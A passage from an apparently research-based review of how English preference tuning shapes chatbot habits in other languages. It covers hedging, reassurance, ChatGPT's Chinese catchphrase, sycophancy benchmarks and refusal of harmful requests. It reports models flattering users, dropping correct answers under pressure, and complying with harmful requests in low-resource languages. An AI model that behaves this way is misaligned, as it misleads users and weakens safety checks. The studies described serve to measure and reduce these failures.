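| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It applies only to answers with strong expressions and assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. That assumption is reasonable for this experiment, where participants never saw the answer, but readers of a full answer might notice some mistakes. The estimates are also rough because the error rates come from general knowledge questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

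The Japanese speakers relied on all three kinds of expression, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. Politeness would help explain this if it is part of why people hedge in Japanese, since readers would have less reason to take a hedge as a warning. The result also means that GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese protects readers less than an English speaker would expect. If a developer adjusted a chatbot's hedging until English speakers relied on it appropriately, Japanese speakers could still trust it too much.

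The most consequential habit may be giving answers without saying how confident the model is. Earlier research found that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is Paris", even more than on answers that express strong confidence. If English raters prefer plain answers and that preference carries over into Japanese, a chatbot could lead Japanese speakers to trust it too much without using any confident phrases. Rathi and colleagues prompted the models to express confidence, so their results don't show how often models leave it out in each language.

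### Advice in 12 languages

Warmth matters most when people ask for personal advice. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English advice forum. They translated the questions into 12 languages, including Japanese, Chinese, German, Spanish and Arabic, and gave them to eight models. Each model answered in the language of the question, and the answers were then translated into English for analysis.

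Won and Hu also tried the common shortcut of giving the model the original English question and telling it to answer in English as a native speaker of, say, Korean. In another condition, the model read the translated question but answered directly in English. They compared all these conditions with ordinary English answers to the English questions.

GPT-4o scored the answers for social attunement (attention to people's feelings and relationships) and for how openly they expressed emotion. A dictionary-based program counted tentative and positive words. The table shows the average difference from ordinary English answers, in standard deviations.

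| Measure | Written in the other language | Question in the other language, answer in English | English question, native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attunement | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.59 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| Tentative words | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Positive tone | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.18 |

Answers in other languages were therefore somewhat cooler than English ones. If attunement scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen English answer would score higher than one in another language about 61% of the time. Attunement was lower than in English by 0.31 in the Romance languages, 0.37 in both the Germanic group and the group of Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and 0.46 in Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

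We would expect roughly this order if a warm manner learned in English carried over best to languages that a model represents much like English. Yoo and colleagues also found that the assistant persona in Spanish was very close to the English one, while the Chinese persona was much further away. But the cooler tone could equally reflect local norms of restraint, or warmth lost in translation. Answers written directly in English differed little from the baseline, even when the question was in another language, so most of the difference arose when the model wrote in the other language or when the answer was translated back.

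Translation may also explain why Won and Hu's results appear to conflict with those of Rathi and colleagues. Rathi and colleagues found far more hedging in Japanese than in English, whereas Won and Hu found the largest fall in tentative words, 0.32, in the East Asian group. A hedge built into a Japanese verb ending can easily disappear in an English translation, so the program would not count it. The East Asian group also includes Chinese, in which Rathi and colleagues found few hedges.

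The models also differed considerably. Attunement fell by 0.14 in Claude Opus 4.6, 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.71 in GPT-5.5. Claude used far fewer tentative words outside English, while two of the Gemma models used slightly more. If English tuning causes some of these changes, its effect varies even between models from the same company.

### Which action the models recommend

Won and Hu asked the models to choose between confronting an issue directly, withdrawing, and taking a less direct route such as mediation. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in both English and the Germanic languages, but only 23.0% of the time in the East Asian languages. Translating the answers can't explain this difference. Poor translation of the questions is not the main reason either, because the figure rose to 33.0% when the researchers translated the East Asian versions back into English and asked the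 models again.

The language of a conversation can therefore change both what a model recommends and how it phrases it. This makes it less likely that chatbots simply translate English advice. Won and Hu did not ask people in any of these countries what they would advise, so it is unclear whether the models understand local customs or are following a stereotype of East Asian indirectness.

The native-speaker persona was a poor substitute for the language itself, so a researcher who wants to know how reassuring a chatbot is in Korean has to test it in that language. With a persona, the models chose confrontation 32.3% of the time on average, compared with 28.8% when working in the other languages. Their answers also contained more positive words but showed less attention to people's feelings. Having any persona at all may explain some of these differences, since the experiment had no native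 English speaker persona for comparison.

A count of positive words can be misleading, as one German example shows. A user asked how to deal with a wife who kept changing plans. Gemma 4 31B's German answer called the user's frustration "completely normal in this situation" before giving advice. Its English answer under a German persona went straight to proposing a deadline for changing plans. GPT-4o rated the German answer as more socially attuned, 5 points to 4. But the word-counting program gave the German answer only 35 for positive tone, against 82 for the English answer, probably because a sympathetic answer has to mention stress and frustration.

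The German answer tells the user that their reaction is normal, as the preferred reply in Lambert's English example does for an anxious user. A single answer is not evidence of a habit, and some sympathy was appropriate here. The experiment probably understates how often models reassure people, because its prompts instructed models to give only the direct answer, without explanation. Won and Hu's scores and word counts do not distinguish needed reassurance from unneeded reassurance.

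### "I will catch you steadily"

The best-known reassuring phrase outside English is ChatGPT's 我会稳稳地接住你, "I will catch you steadily". According to WIRED's *ChatGPT Has ‘Goblin’ Mania in the US* (2026), the chatbot uses it even when a user asks for help with a maths problem or an image. Sometimes it adds that it is not hiding, withdrawing or running away. Before ChatGPT made the phrase famous, Chinese speakers mostly used it in psychotherapy, where catching someone means giving them room to talk about their feelings.

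Wu and colleagues suggest testing for what they call canned empathy by asking whether the reassurance addresses the specifics of what the user disclosed. "I will catch you steadily" clearly fails this test as a reply to a maths problem, because the user disclosed nothing.

The evidence that ChatGPT overuses the phrase is anecdotal, and no measured frequency is available. Chinese users have shared many examples, and one widely shared image shows the chatbot as an inflatable rescue cushion. OpenAI joked about the phrase in a sample image for a new model in April 2026. *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (2026), an essay from the popular-science outlet 果壳 (Guokr), ranks the phrase among the four most famous AI habits in Chinese. However, people are more likely to share the strangest replies than ordinary ones, so the phrase's fame doesn't show how often ChatGPT uses it.

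### A literal translation

One explanation is that the phrase is an awkward translation of "I've got you". The English phrase is short and casual and can mean "I understand" or "I'll support you", while the Chinese version is long and intense. One user showed WIRED chats in which the model used *jiezhu*, "catch", probably in place of "understand".

The essay *Where the "AI Flavor" in Chinese Writing Actually Comes From* gives a similar example. A model told the essay's author that it had "caught" three pieces of feedback, where a Chinese speaker would say "received" or "noted down". The essay argues that the model was copying the English use of "catch" for ideas. A reward for soothing users wouldn't obviously explain this use, which has nothing to do with comfort. However, the examples come from the author's own conversations, and the essay gives no count of them.

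Literal translation from English is also a plausible explanation, because newer models do it elsewhere. In *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) collects complaints about the baffling Chinese that models use when discussing code. One example is 单腿哑火, roughly "single leg misfires". A user traced it to the English "one leg is dead", where a leg is one of two parallel or backup paths in a system.

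But translation alone leaves much of the catchphrase unexplained. Nothing in "I've got you" corresponds to "steadily", and the Chinese phrase was already used in therapy. More importantly, a mistranslation would explain the strange wording but not why the model offers support to someone who needs help with algebra. For that, ChatGPT would have to say "I've got you" in similar situations in English, or have learned from Chinese examples that used the phrase in such situations.

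### A reward for soothing users

The other explanation is that training rewarded ChatGPT for comforting people. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, told WIRED that developers have no good way to tell a model that a phrase is good once but bad when repeated ten times. Ordinary preference pairs do have this limitation, because a rater who compares two answers may reasonably prefer the kinder one without seeing the thousands of other answers that contain the same sentence, or the irritation they cause. The DPO formula also has no term for repetition across conversations.

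A reward for soothing answers would also explain why the phrase appears with other emotional ones, whereas a mistranslation of "I've got you" could account for only that phrase. 中华网's *网络流行语稳稳地接住你是什么梗* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese news portal, lists several others, including "This time I understand, I really understand" and "I have to say this very seriously". In an example from Guokr's essay, a user asks whether they will lose muscle if they skip the gym, and is told that they are not lazy and their body needs rest, though they hadn't mentioned laziness.

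The direct evidence for such a reward is weak. The news portal says, without data, that training gave high scores to sympathetic phrases. WIRED cites Anthropic's finding that people's preference judgments favour sycophantic answers, but agreeing with users is different from comforting them. OpenAI's goblin case shows that a small reward can spread a phrase widely, but not that one did so here. It is also unclear who would have preferred this sentence. Wilkins, in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, suggests that raters favour familiar turns of phrase over foreign-sounding ones. Chinese raters with that preference would presumably have marked the sentence down, unless it still seemed fresh and sincere when they saw it.

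Even if a reward was responsible, it need not have come from English preference data. Chinese raters may have liked gentle answers, or Chinese fine-tuning examples may have borrowed from counselling texts. WIRED reports that ChatGPT also overuses 砍一刀 ("help me cut it once"), a slogan from the Chinese shopping company PDD, so at least one of its habits clearly didn't come from English. If Claude and DeepSeek now use the catchphrase too, as some users say, they may have learned it from ChatGPT's output or from shared training data.

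### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible, because a reward could determine how often the model comforts people and translation could determine the words it uses. WIRED's reporter suspects both played a part. On this account, the habit of reassurance would have carried over from English tuning, and the model would have expressed it in unnatural Chinese. That fits the prediction that meaning carries over more easily than form, but it remains a guess until someone tests the effects of the reward and of translation separately.

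A simple first test would be to ask ChatGPT the same unemotional questions in English and Chinese. If it often says "I've got you" in English where it says "I will catch you" in Chinese, the translation explanation becomes more likely. If it reassures English users just as often but in other words, the habit may be shared while the wording has a separate Chinese source. If it rarely reassures English users, the next place to look would be the Chinese training data.

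Researchers could also test a reward model on three versions of each Chinese answer: one with the catchphrase, one with a plain 我明白 ("I understand") and one with neither. Higher scores for both reassuring versions would suggest that the model rewards reassurance in general, while a higher score for the catchphrase alone would suggest that it rewards that wording. Including maths questions would show whether reassurance raises scores even where it has no purpose.

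To find out whether English preferences are a cause, researchers would need to run the two-copy test on unneeded reassurance. They could run it twice, first with Chinese fine-tuning examples translated from English and then with examples written by native Chinese speakers. If unneeded reassurance increased by a similar amount both times, but "I will catch you" appeared only after training on the translated examples, English preferences would explain the habit and translation would explain the phrase.

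## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can do more harm than soothing phrases, because it can leave users with false beliefs. Researchers use the word for several behaviours that need different tests. A model may agree with an opinion the user has stated, such as a view on immigration. Such questions often have no correct answer, so the test is whether the model's position changes with the user's. A model may also change a factual answer because the user objects without giving a reason. Or it may flatter the user, for example by telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

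*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for this kind of flattery, compared 11 models with people. When users asked for advice or described their own clear wrongdoing, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they sided with whichever party was asking. The paper also found that preference datasets reward such answers, which suggests that preference tuning encourages flattery. The studies that compare languages mostly examine instead whether models agree with users' opinions or give in to pressure.

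### Two opposite predictions

Preference tuning in English could make a model agree with users more or less often. If raters like answers that agree with them, tuning will teach the model to agree. But developers also train models to correct false claims and turn down dangerous requests, which could teach the model to agree less. Either habit should carry over better to languages that the model represents similarly to English.

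The figures below are invented. They show how often a model would agree with a mistaken user if the rate started at 40% in every language, English tuning moved the English rate by 20 points, and the carry-over ratio were 0.9 for Spanish and 0.4 for Swahili.

| Language | Before tuning | After tuning that teaches agreement | After tuning that teaches resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 60% | 20% |
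| Spanish | 40% | 58% | 22% |
| Swahili | 40% | 48% | 32% |

If tuning teaches models to agree with the user, sycophancy should be highest in English and nearly as high in Spanish. If it teaches them to resist agreeing, sycophancy should be highest in Swahili. The carry-over ratios are the same in both cases, so a high rate of sycophancy in Swahili could mean that learned resistance failed to carry over, rather than that learned agreement did.

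Real models may agree with users at different rates in different languages even before English preference tuning. They also tend to be less accurate in low-resource languages, which could make them more likely to abandon an answer when a user disagrees. The pattern across languages can therefore only suggest which lesson the models learned from English tuning.

### Fixed answers in 38 languages

The largest study fits the resistance prediction. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities. In each prompt, a user states a view and invites the model to agree. The researchers wrote one answer that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, then used translation models to translate the prompts and answers into 37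 other languages.

The tested models wrote nothing. Shah and colleagues instead calculated how probable each model found the two fixed answers. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the score is

S(x, y) = ( log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N₋₁) ) / N

An answer's score is its average log-probability per token. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer scores higher, and its sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which that happens.

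Dividing by N keeps an answer from winning just because it is short. Suppose the agreeing answer has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and the disagreeing answer has 20 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −12 and −20, so the agreeing answer would win without the division. With it, the disagreeing answer wins, because −1.0 is higher than −1.2.

The table groups the languages by how much training text is available. The "untrained" group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual fine-tuning data.

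| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 untrained languages | Gap between high-resource and untrained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 |
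| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 |

Sarvam-M specialises in Indian languages, which make up most of the low-resource group, and it was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Gemma 3 also did about as well in both. Shah and colleagues conclude that models learn to resist users' false or harmful claims only in languages that their training covers well.

### Whether the scores measure agreement

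That conclusion is doubtful, because a model choosing at random would score 50%. If Sarvam-M couldn't tell the two Khmer answers apart, its rate would be about 50%. Compared with 20.5%, that would look like a steep rise in sycophancy, even though the model wouldn't be agreeing with anyone. Three of the six models scored between 55% and 57% in the untrained languages. With nearly 25,000 prompts per model in that group, the excess over 50% isn't due to chance, but a slight bias towards the wording of the agreeing answers could explain it.

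The published examples suggest that such a bias might come from the wording of the agreeing answers, which begin with "Yes" and repeat more of the user's words than the other answers do. For example, when one user suggests that taxation is "basically theft" and that smart people find ways around it, the agreeing answer mentions both theft and smart people. A model with a poor grasp of Khmer can still predict words that appear in the prompt.

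This would matter most in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens, because the later pieces of a repeated word are easy to predict from the first. Shah and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word in the general-purpose models. They argue that splitting words weakens the model's grasp of their meaning, so it fails to apply what it learned about resisting sycophancy. The correlation could also arise just because the score is an average over tokens.

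Translation quality may also differ between the groups. The program TowerInstruct translated nine high-resource languages, and another program, NLLB, translated 13 languages that were not high-resource. Two bilingual volunteers per language checked whether the translations kept their meaning, but not whether the two answers sounded equally natural. This omission is serious because the Swedish subtitle experiment used much the same comparison of probabilities to measure which wording a model treats as more idiomatic.

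The results by topic also suggest that the models have general trouble telling the answers apart. For Qwen, the gap between high-resource and untrained languages was 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 on neutral ones, and the gaps were similarly even for most of the other models. Safety training concentrates on dangerous topics, so if its effects had failed to carry over, the gap should probably have been clearly larger there. Shah and colleagues instead see these results as a failure to protect users where it matters most.

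A simple control would score the same two answers after a message from a user who holds the opposite view. If the model still favoured the "Yes" answer, the user's opinion couldn't be the reason. Testing the base models would show whether tuning contributed to the gap. The study did neither, so it shows that the models' preferences change in poorly covered languages, but not that they agree with users more.

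### Right answers that models give up

Factual questions avoid some of these problems because researchers can check whether the model's initial answer, before any objection, was right. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models the same 200 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and half from a multilingual knowledge test.

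The user then objected in one of four ways: stating flatly that the answer was incorrect, claiming that most people disagreed, expressing doubt, or saying that a second look would mean a lot. The user never suggested another answer. Pokharel and Agrawal sorted the trials by whether the first answer was right and whether the model then changed it. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, each group's share of all trials was as follows.

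| | Kept its answer | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 24.46% ("robust") | 23.38% ("true sycophancy") |
| First answer wrong | 10.96% ("honest uncertainty") | 41.21% ("uninformed deference") |

Llama changed a wrong answer in 41.21% of trials and a right answer in 23.38%, for a total of 64.59%. In a study that counted only changes, all of these would be classed as sycophantic, even though the model's first answer was wrong in nearly two thirds of them. Llama changed 79% of its wrong answers and 49% of its right ones, so whether it changed an answer depended somewhat on whether that answer was right.

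Across the three models, 40 to 45% of the changes from a wrong answer were to the right one. If that holds for Llama on TruthfulQA, the objections corrected it in about 17 or 18% of trials and misled it in 23%. Its accuracy would then have fallen by about 5 to 7 points, far less than one might expect from the figure of 64.59%.

Comparisons between languages are better when they include only questions the model first answered correctly. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer on TruthfulQA.

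| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.34% | 64.29% | 25.63% |
| Spanish | 45.74% | 30.00% | 18.83% |
| French | 46.50% | 45.90% | 23.75% |
| Russian | 52.63% | 39.29% | 16.44% |
| Chinese | 48.12% | 21.83% | 20.45% |
| Japanese | 47.30% | 10.42% | 23.03% |

Qwen's results are the best evidence for the prediction that English tuning teaches models to agree with users. Qwen gave in to users most in English, less in the other European languages and least in Chinese and Japanese. The order was the same on the knowledge test, with 62.67% in English and 25.48% in Japanese. Lack of knowledge can't explain this pattern, because Qwen answered more questions correctly in English than in Japanese.

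The fit is only rough, though, because the Spanish rate should have been nearly as high as the English rate but was less than half of it. Alibaba may have tuned Qwen separately in Chinese, as the unusual Chinese persona of a later Qwen model also suggests. The other two models show no comparable pattern. Llama yielded about half the time in every language, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 21%.

With only 100 questions per language, small differences between languages mean little. In English, Qwen got 70 questions right, faced four objections to each answer, and gave up its answer in 180 of the 280 trials (64%). In Japanese, it got 60 right and gave up its answer in 25 of 240 trials (10%). The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat the four trials on each question as independent. Even if each question counted only once, the margins would be about 11 points in English and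 8 in Japanese, so Qwen's 54-point gap is clearly real. GPT-5.4 mini's differences between languages could easily be chance.

The type of objection mattered more than the language for GPT-5.4 mini. It gave up 38.74% of its right answers on TruthfulQA when the user flatly called them incorrect, but only 13 to 17% after the other objections. Llama gave way most often to the emotional appeal. A study that used a single kind of objection could therefore rank these models differently depending on which one it used.

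Pokharel and Agrawal also tried telling the models to reason briefly in English before answering. This lowered the rate at which the models gave up right answers by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model and test. Reasoning in the language of the question helped about as much, so the benefit probably comes mostly from reasoning rather than from English. If English itself triggered a learned habit of agreement, we might expect reasoning in English to raise the rate instead.

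### Opinions from tweets

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) found the reverse of Qwen's pattern. They translated 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into five languages and asked three models, all now old, whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral. The table shows the share of opinions each model agreed with.

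| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |

Agreement was fairly low in English and high in Arabic. Aldahlawi and colleagues attribute this partly to measures against sycophancy working better in English. But neither prediction explains why Gemini agreed with 2% of the opinions in Portuguese and 35% in Spanish, since the two languages are closely related and both have plenty of training text. Small wording differences in the translated request for a stance seem a more likely reason.

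The prompts also don't test agreement with the user. They begin "One of my friends thinks that", so the model could disagree without contradicting the user. A model may also agree with an opinion because it would express the same view unprompted. To detect sycophancy, researchers would have to present the opposite opinion too and see whether the model agreed with both.

Some of the difference comes from how often the models took a side. Claude was neutral on 328 of the 353 opinions in English but on only 184 in Arabic. When it took a side, it agreed 44% of the time in English and 43% in Arabic, so it agreed with more opinions in Arabic because it was neutral less often. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, agreed with all 160 of the opinions on which it took a side in Arabic, compared with 62% in English. An automated judge classified the answers, and people checked its work only in English and Arabic.

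### Hindi prompts with and without local detail

Translated prompts may not cover the subjects people would raise in another language. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, had four models choose between a sycophantic and a principled answer to 50 prompts. Sycophancy was 12 to 16 points higher for Hindi prompts adapted to Indian culture than for the English ones.

Sattigeri also tested a literal Hindi translation of the English prompts on one model, a version of Qwen 2.5 built for programming. Translation raised the rate of sycophantic choices by 2 percentage points, and cultural adaptation raised it by another 14. These figures work out to no sycophantic choices out of 50 in English, one in literal Hindi and eight in adapted Hindi.

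That is too few to measure either effect well. The contrast between one and eight is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a single model. It suggests that the situation a user describes can matter more than the language they use. Across all four models, the largest differences were in requests for advice, where the gap reached 25 points for Mistral. Adapting a prompt can also make the sycophantic answer more reasonable, for instance when that answer recommends deferring to a parent where that is the local norm. A fair test would also give the models the adapted prompts in English, to separate the effect of the Indian setting from that of Hindi.

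Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, tested models in English and in several varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. Sycophancy differed even between varieties of the same language, but each model family was weak on the same subjects across languages. This suggests that the weaknesses have some common source, but not that the source is English tuning.

### Which comparisons are fair

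The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test largely different things. Pokharel and Agrawal's six languages all have plenty of training text, so their results can't show what happens in Khmer. Shah and colleagues include Khmer, but their high-resource average combines English with 18 other languages, so it can't show whether English differs from them. A model could easily defend facts less well in English than in Japanese and still agree with more opinions in Khmer than in English.

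A further difficulty is that a model may change its answer more often in one language simply because it was less sure there. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to separate the two. They compare the probability of the model's own answer with that of another option, both before and after a user names that option:

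lead = log( p₀(own) / p₀(named) )

push = lead − log( p(own) / p(named) )

Here p₀ is the probability before the user's suggestion and p is the probability after it. The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 in both English and Hindi, but the model's lead is 3 in English and 1 in Hindi. The model keeps its English answer and changes its Hindi one, although the user influenced it equally in both languages.

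Pokharel and Agrawal look only at right answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Llama got 56% of the TruthfulQA questions right in English and 37% in Japanese. If every question had four options and the model guessed evenly when it didn't know, about a quarter of its right answers in English would be guesses, compared with more than half in Japanese. Guesses should be easier to overturn, yet Llama's right answers were overturned slightly less often in Japanese. If its answers had been equally firm in both languages, Llama might have yielded clearly less often in Japanese than in English, as Qwen did.

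The fairest available comparison is therefore between languages within one model, on the same questions and with equally firm answers. This can show in which languages a finished model gives in to the user more, but not what English tuning contributed.

In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) trained models to choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. They report that sycophancy fell across 11 languages. If any of those languages was absent from the training examples, the drop in that language would be evidence of carry-over.

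### Whether the tendency is older than tuning

If a base model already tends to agree with users, English preference tuning can't have created that tendency. Many researchers blame preference tuning for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues make a theoretical case that it amplifies agreement, but they describe the earlier evidence as mostly observational. Tests of open projects at each training stage provide more direct evidence, though so far they have mainly been in English.

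In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on every stage of three such projects. The table shows two of them. The rates for pressure are the share of right answers the model gave up. For opinions, a rate of 50% would mean the model agreed and disagreed equally often.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
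|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding under pressure | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Yielding under pressure | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agreeing with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattery | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flattery | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

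The base models already agreed with most opinions, and supervised fine-tuning introduced much of the flattery. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models are small, however, and the much larger OLMo 3.1 32B became clearly more agreeable during preference tuning (DPO).

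The preference data somewhat favoured sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a direction inside each model that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and the preferred answers lay further along it on average than the rejected ones. But the fine-tuning data scored about as high in two of the three projects and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. Larger, preference-tuned models had written many of these examples, so raters' tastes could still have influenced the fine-tuning data indirectly.

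Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, every base model moved towards the claim, and moved further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training made some models more sensitive to such claims but largely kept the same ranking of sources.

Models began giving up answers in conversation later in training. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, especially high-confidence ones. Every tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally confident. In the Tülu 3 family, yielding peaked after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, yielding increased at every stage.

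This seems to contradict the table above, in which base models yield more than tuned ones, although both studies include Tülu 3 and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their methods differed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used written answers and a series of increasingly forceful objections, some with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a single bare objection and read the model's choice from its probabilities. Base models handle conversation poorly, so their results depend heavily on the test method. In both studies, however, DPO reduced yielding in Tülu 3, and yielding rose at DPO in the OLMo models tested. English preference tuning can apparently teach either of the lessons behind the two predictions, depending on the recipe.

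The internal direction for sycophancy forms even earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had early versions of OLMo 3 write about a character who was either sycophantic or the opposite, then took the difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases. They could extract a working direction after only 0.22% of the base model's training. Adding that early direction to the final chatbot's internal states still made its answers more sycophantic.

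Finding a direction for a trait shows that a model can represent the trait, but doesn't measure how often the model displays it. In OLMo 3, later training changed how easily the direction could bring out sycophancy, and the main reduction came during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction in Apertus that also appeared early and lasted. Apertus was trained on many more languages, but they didn't compare the direction across them.

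If a multilingual base model already tends to agree with users in Arabic or Hindi, English preference tuning isn't needed to explain why a chatbot built on it does the same. English tuning might still strengthen or weaken that tendency. Tülu 3 and OLMo are the obvious models to check, since their public versions could be given Yao and colleagues' test in other languages, with questions written by native speakers.

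## Refusing requests

Training a chatbot to refuse some requests in English could affect both whether it refuses in other languages and how it words the refusal, such as by including an apology, an explanation or an offer of something else. Refusing a harmless request is closer to a rhetorical habit than refusing a harmful one, which isn't a habit because the situation calls for it. Using the same formula for every refusal is also closer to a habit.

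### Teaching refusal in English

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests, and trained them using DPO on 2,889 English pairs in which the preferred answer always refused a harmful request. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,400 harmful requests per language, for 7 of the 12 European languages tested.

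| Language | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |

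Tuning on English alone reduced harmful answers by at least 73% in all 12 languages, with the smallest reduction in the larger model's Slovenian answers. The carry-over ratio is misleading here because it depends on how many harmful answers the model gave before tuning. For the larger model, the ratio would be lower in German (0.60) than in Slovenian (0.66), even though almost no harmful answers remained in German.

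In 7 of the 11 languages, the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers after tuning on English pairs than after tuning on the same number of pairs in the language itself. In Polish, for example, the rate was 2.0% after tuning on English and 3.4% after tuning on Polish.

Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English-only tuning doesn't ensure safety in other languages, and the larger model's Slovak and Slovenian results support this conclusion. Tuning on all 12 languages cut that model's average rate from 5.1% to 0.5%, though it also used 12 times as many pairs. In the smaller model, the same change raised the average from 2.5% to 3.5%.

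The experiment probably overstates how well a new behaviour carries over. Meta had already trained the original models to refuse, so the English pairs may have partly restored a behaviour the models had learned in several languages. The models may also have learned to refuse harmless requests, since every preferred answer was a refusal, but the researchers didn't measure this.

Oddly, the smaller model did much better in Slovenian than the larger one, possibly because it often stopped answering in Slovenian. After English-only tuning, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model almost always kept to the user's language. If the smaller model switched to English to refuse, its tendency to refuse carried over to Slovenian requests without the ability to write the refusal in Slovenian.

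### Harmful requests to finished chatbots

Researchers first reported in 2023 and 2024 that safety training carried over unevenly to other languages. *PowerBench* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 refused harmful requests in English that it answered in low-resource languages. Users could also get harmful answers unintentionally by asking in one of these languages.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that the gap was still large in three small models. Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of translated harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Between the top and bottom groups, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%.

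The amount of text in a language only partly explains how well refusal carries over to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 3.5% in German, but with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, though both of those languages have plenty of text. In Yoruba it complied with 82.9%. This roughly fits the prediction that English tuning carries over best to languages that a model represents much like English.

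Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found similar contrasts among languages with little available text. Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, but with 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

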